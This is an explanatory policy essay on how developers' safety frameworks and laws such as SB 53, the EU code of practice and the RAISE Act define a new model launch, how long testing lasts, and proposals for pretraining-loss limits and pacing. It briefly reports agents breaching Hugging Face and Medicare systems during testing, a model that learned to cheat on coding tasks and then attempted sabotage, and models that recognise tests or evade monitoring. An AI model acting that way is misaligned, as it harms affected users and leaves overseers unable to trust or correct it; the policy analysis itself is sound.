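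The reply is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because most criminals can't get access to a model until its public launch. Anthropic and the US government were arguing about the danger of such misuse when Fable 5 went offline. But the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches required only a capable agent with a task and a way to reach somebody else's computer, not a malicious user.

### What the law requires before release

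California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the law defines such incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a data breach like the one in Australia might not count.

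Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to assessing and reducing the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but they have to give regulators a full safety report only around the time they put the model on the European market. AI regulation still centers on duties at release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also found.

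Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have moved the Medicare report from 10 September to 27 August or earlier, but it would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. Requiring companies to monitor and log what their agents do would probably have helped more.

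### An earlier launch that outsiders cannot see

When a company uses a much more capable model internally before release, the risk still rises suddenly. The model's abilities may grow gradually during training, but its access jumps on the day someone first gives it tools, credentials or a network connection. As with a public launch, someone decides to take this step, so the company can prepare for it.

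OpenAI has begun to treat internal use as a kind of launch. For Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. But a check before staff start using a model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which happened during training or testing. OpenAI also finds out how dangerous a model is partly by giving it tools and seeing what it can do. The first such test of a much stronger model therefore needs the precautions of a launch, before anyone knows whether they are necessary.

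The internal test is the equivalent of a shuttle launch for accidents caused by the model itself, while the public release is the equivalent for misuse by customers. A company that takes three large steps in a year would then face about six especially risky days, and outsiders would usually know only the dates of the three public releases.

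## Which changes company policies and laws treat as a new model

A rule that requires a heavy review before every launch has to define a launch. Companies and lawmakers have tried to define one by the computing power used to train a model, the time since its last full tests, the gain in what it can do, or the developer's own judgement that a change is substantial. The same release can count as a new model under one definition and an update under another.

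### Triggers in company policies

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months in any case. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power and twice the efficiency has four times as much. If a company's computing power and efficiency both tripled in a year, its effective compute would grow ninefold, and would quadruple about every seven and a half months (ln 4/ln 9 = 0.63 years).

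Anthropic's three-month limit between tests was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. In 2024 the company exceeded it by three days. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that the extra time produced better tests, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. From October 2024, it had to run its full tests on any model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them, which meant a model with either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

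Using the last fully tested model as a fixed baseline catches small updates that add up. If each update raises effective compute by 10%, none looks important next to the one before it, but the fifteenth brings the total to about 4.2 times (1.1^15) that of the last fully tested model, which triggers the tests. NASA's O-ring reviews had no such baseline.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on a schedule instead. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. A release can therefore appear in the next report without anyone deciding whether it counts as new. But four of the Claude models on Epoch AI's list came out within 96 days, so all four could fall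 between two reports. Anthropic also provides for updates on individual models between scheduled reports, and it refined that part of the policy in May.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from numerical triggers too.

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or three months (2023) | Risk Reports every three to six months, with off-cycle updates (2026) |
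| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not cover (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | First outside release of a frontier model, and later versions with significant gains (2025) |

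OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers, among other things, every frontier model the company plans to release, any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires another risk assessment when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

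These rules fit the evidence on training better than the old ones, because a large step can come from reinforcement learning on an existing base. They also leave more to the company's judgement. Outsiders can't check what counts as "meaningful", whereas they could have checked whether Anthropic had reached the old threshold of a factor of four if they knew the effective compute.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because when it launched Opus 4.5 it had promised one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities.

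Companies have a reason to avoid any label that carries heavy duties. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see this as an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Version 3 of the policy reduces the incentive, partly by dropping the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund disliked that change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They still object that the company largely evaluates its own work.

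### California's "substantially modified version"

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and to do the same for any "substantially modified version" of an older one. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each of these developers to explain in its published framework how it decides what qualifies.

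This is a reasonable way to write a law about a technology that changes so quickly, and it gives the public a stated criterion to hold the company to. But two developers could make the same change and only one would have to report it. A lenient criterion that compares each version only with the previous one could also let a long series of small changes go unreported.

"Frontier model", by contrast, is defined numerically, as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If a model was trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, a later round of reinforcement learning that used another 0.2 × 10^26 would bring it within the definition, so the legal duty would arise from an update rather than a launch.

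The threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some frontier models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

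McCandlish did not say which models fell below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, notes a clarification that the figure already includes the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above the threshold and several other Opus models being below it. If that guess is right, the law still covers Anthropic's largest models, but the company could release some very capable ones without being legally required to publish a transparency report.

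Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. A lower threshold would help for a while, but if algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, then after about two years and one month a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

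New York's legislature used the same 10^26 figure when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision would have covered some small but capable models that a compute threshold alone misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

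The US government has relied less on definitions. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the federal AI Safety Institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the public announcement did not explain what made a model major. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, it named the models it wanted to restrict. Naming models lets officials act quickly without arguing about categories, but developers cannot prepare for restrictions whose criteria are unwritten.

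### One model from pretraining to retirement

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its pretraining run. Anything the same developer does to the model after that, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's base model, the two would count as one model, despite their very different capability scores.

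When another company modifies a model, it takes on a provider's duties for its changes only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and the model is in the EU's highest-risk class, the threshold is a third of that class's 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

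DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a model can improve below that threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1's additional training took about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5% of the 2.79 million used for the base model. With that training, R1 solved about twice as many competition problems as DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's published weights would have fallen short of the EU's threshold, which would have required more than six times as much computing power.

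The original developer, however, may have to reassess a model's risks even when it still counts as the "same model." Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must update their safety report when a change materially undermines the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. More post-training or access to new tools can do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The code also generally requires developers to update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

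Requiring a company to check whether each part of its earlier safety argument is still true is a better test than asking whether a model is new. For example, an argument that a model cannot help with hacking because it cannot run programs fails once the company adds a code tool. The test's weakness is that the developer usually judges its own argument and has an interest in finding that little has changed.

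### Four releases as test cases

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, is the kind of launch these policies were written for. Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for the first time, with stronger filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and better protection of the weights. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under the same policy, Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 that day with the older safeguards, even though it had the same version number.

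Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the new security standard. The standard had previously not required protection against sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a company that writes its own rules can change the requirements for a launch just before it happens.

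In July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that combined web browsing, research and computer use in one system. It was not a new model generation, but it was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" for biological and chemical risk. As with Opus 4, this was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework covers agents and significant new features as well as new models, so the review did not have to wait for GPT-5.

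OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers in April 2025 without a system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that usually accompanies a major model. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model. That was defensible, since OpenAI had stronger reasoning models and released o3 two days later. But GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems on a widely used programming test, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, and AI Futures Project suspects that it was a new base model that OpenAI later built others on. If so, the EU's guidelines would treat GPT-4.1 as a new model and might treat o3 as a version of GPT-4o, although their capabilities suggest the reverse.

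In the 2026 case, Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on a hacking test after extra reinforcement learning on the same base. Under the EU's guidelines it is the same model as K3, though such a gain would be a strong reason to redo the safety argument. Google DeepMind's rule would require a new assessment because the capabilities increased materially. Anthropic's old rule is harder to apply because it depends on whether the extra training raised performance on the risk-related tests as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would.

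Some changes meet almost none of these tests. The flattering version of GPT-4o had no dangerous new ability, and safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic harm. The instructions that made Grok praise Hitler were a few lines of text. The gap is more serious when an engineer switches off a filter by mistake, because every rule based on a planned release depends on somebody knowing that they are making a change. Only monitoring would detect the mistake before the next periodic report.

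### How long developers test before a release

A rule that triggers a review does little good if the review is too short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Washington Post had earlier reported that OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in 2024.

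OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is probably true for questions that a computer can mark. Outside evaluators had somewhat longer than the shortest figure. METR had about three weeks with o3, but cautioned that this was a short time and that more effort might have revealed greater abilities.

The Financial Times also reported that companies often test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. OpenAI considered the two versions practically the same, but under a rule based on changes, someone would have to check this. A late round of training can alter behaviour that standard tests do not measure, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

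The reports fairly clearly show that OpenAI shortened its testing between 2023 and 2025, but later evidence does not establish a trend for the industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at least 27 days after determining that it might have critical hacking abilities, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for nine weeks. Moonshot, however, published Kimi K3's weights only about eleven days after putting the model on its own servers. These periods measure different things, and developers rarely publish how many days they spent on testing itself.

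More time also helps only if testers use it well. In its review of 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But when a hurried test misses an ability, testers see the same reassuring result as if the model lacked it.

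### A common limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", rather than on release dates or version names. No developer would train past a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of the progress needed is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of misbehaviour.

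*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognizing tests. Developers should therefore agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would include use inside the company.

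That range is narrow. OpenAI's base models would cross it in about seven weeks at the recent rate of decline that Cotra and Denain fitted (0.156 a year), compared with about eleven months at the rate before 2026. A single new base model could also skip the range entirely, so developers would have to agree on the limit well before they approached it.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models appear closer to a fixed limit. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss on a shared text by its number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026).

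### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's data but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The first is that loss doesn't capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

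Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat with almost no downside, because some changes to training make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to certain tokens that make up 0.2% of the test text. Each of those tokens has a loss of about 20.7, which raises the average loss by roughly 0.04. At OpenAI's recent pace, this would hide about three months of progress. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain suspicious models briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that it may be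 unclear what counts as cheating, since a company can have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective.

The third objection is that if the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then attempted sabotage supports this concern. Anthropic also argues, according to Lorica, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

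Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem and asked for measurements besides loss, so the disagreement is smaller than it may seem. Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but a company could manipulate them too, for example by giving a model little time to reason during the official tests.

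### Unused progress

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. Their main additional concern is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit kept companies from using them. If methods tripled in efficiency each year and a limit held for six months, a company could apply a 1.7-fold improvement all at once when the limit ended. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer who had not agreed to the limit.

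A rule meant to slow development could make the next launch larger, which is awkward for the shuttle comparison. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is valuable in itself, and that developers could lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining methods too.

They are less worried than Kaplan about reinforcement learning. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, but they treat this as a reason to add more limits later. They and Kaplan disagree about whether an incomplete limit makes things worse. It would if it led companies to do much more reinforcement learning than they otherwise would. Companies already do a great deal of it, so the increase may be modest, but neither side has an estimate.

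### A waiting period after training

Anthropic has adopted a small trigger of its own, which Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of a broader proposal for legislation. For 14 days after training a model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research to make later models more capable. Because the period begins after training, it applies to the model's launch inside the company, regardless of whether or when the company releases it publicly.

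The trigger is ambiguous. Training has no clear end, so it is not obvious when the 14 days begin. And if "the frontier" means the best model from any company, Anthropic could train a model much better than its own earlier ones but slightly worse than OpenAI's best, and have no duty to wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. In Häggström's scenario, AI begins to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of Claude follow, and the two-week waits add up to 84 days. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a first step. Two weeks could be enough to catch an obvious fault, but would probably not have been enough to catch the Medicare breach, which OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find in its records.

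The legislation Amodei proposes would go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles, which include testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. These evaluators could see a large reinforcement learning run or a risky new tool even if the company had not called it a launch.

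Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, whether it goes into one large run or hundreds of small ones. This limit would not require a definition of a new model, so a company could not avoid it by calling a new generation an update. A company could still avoid it by describing capability research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss research that speeds up AI.
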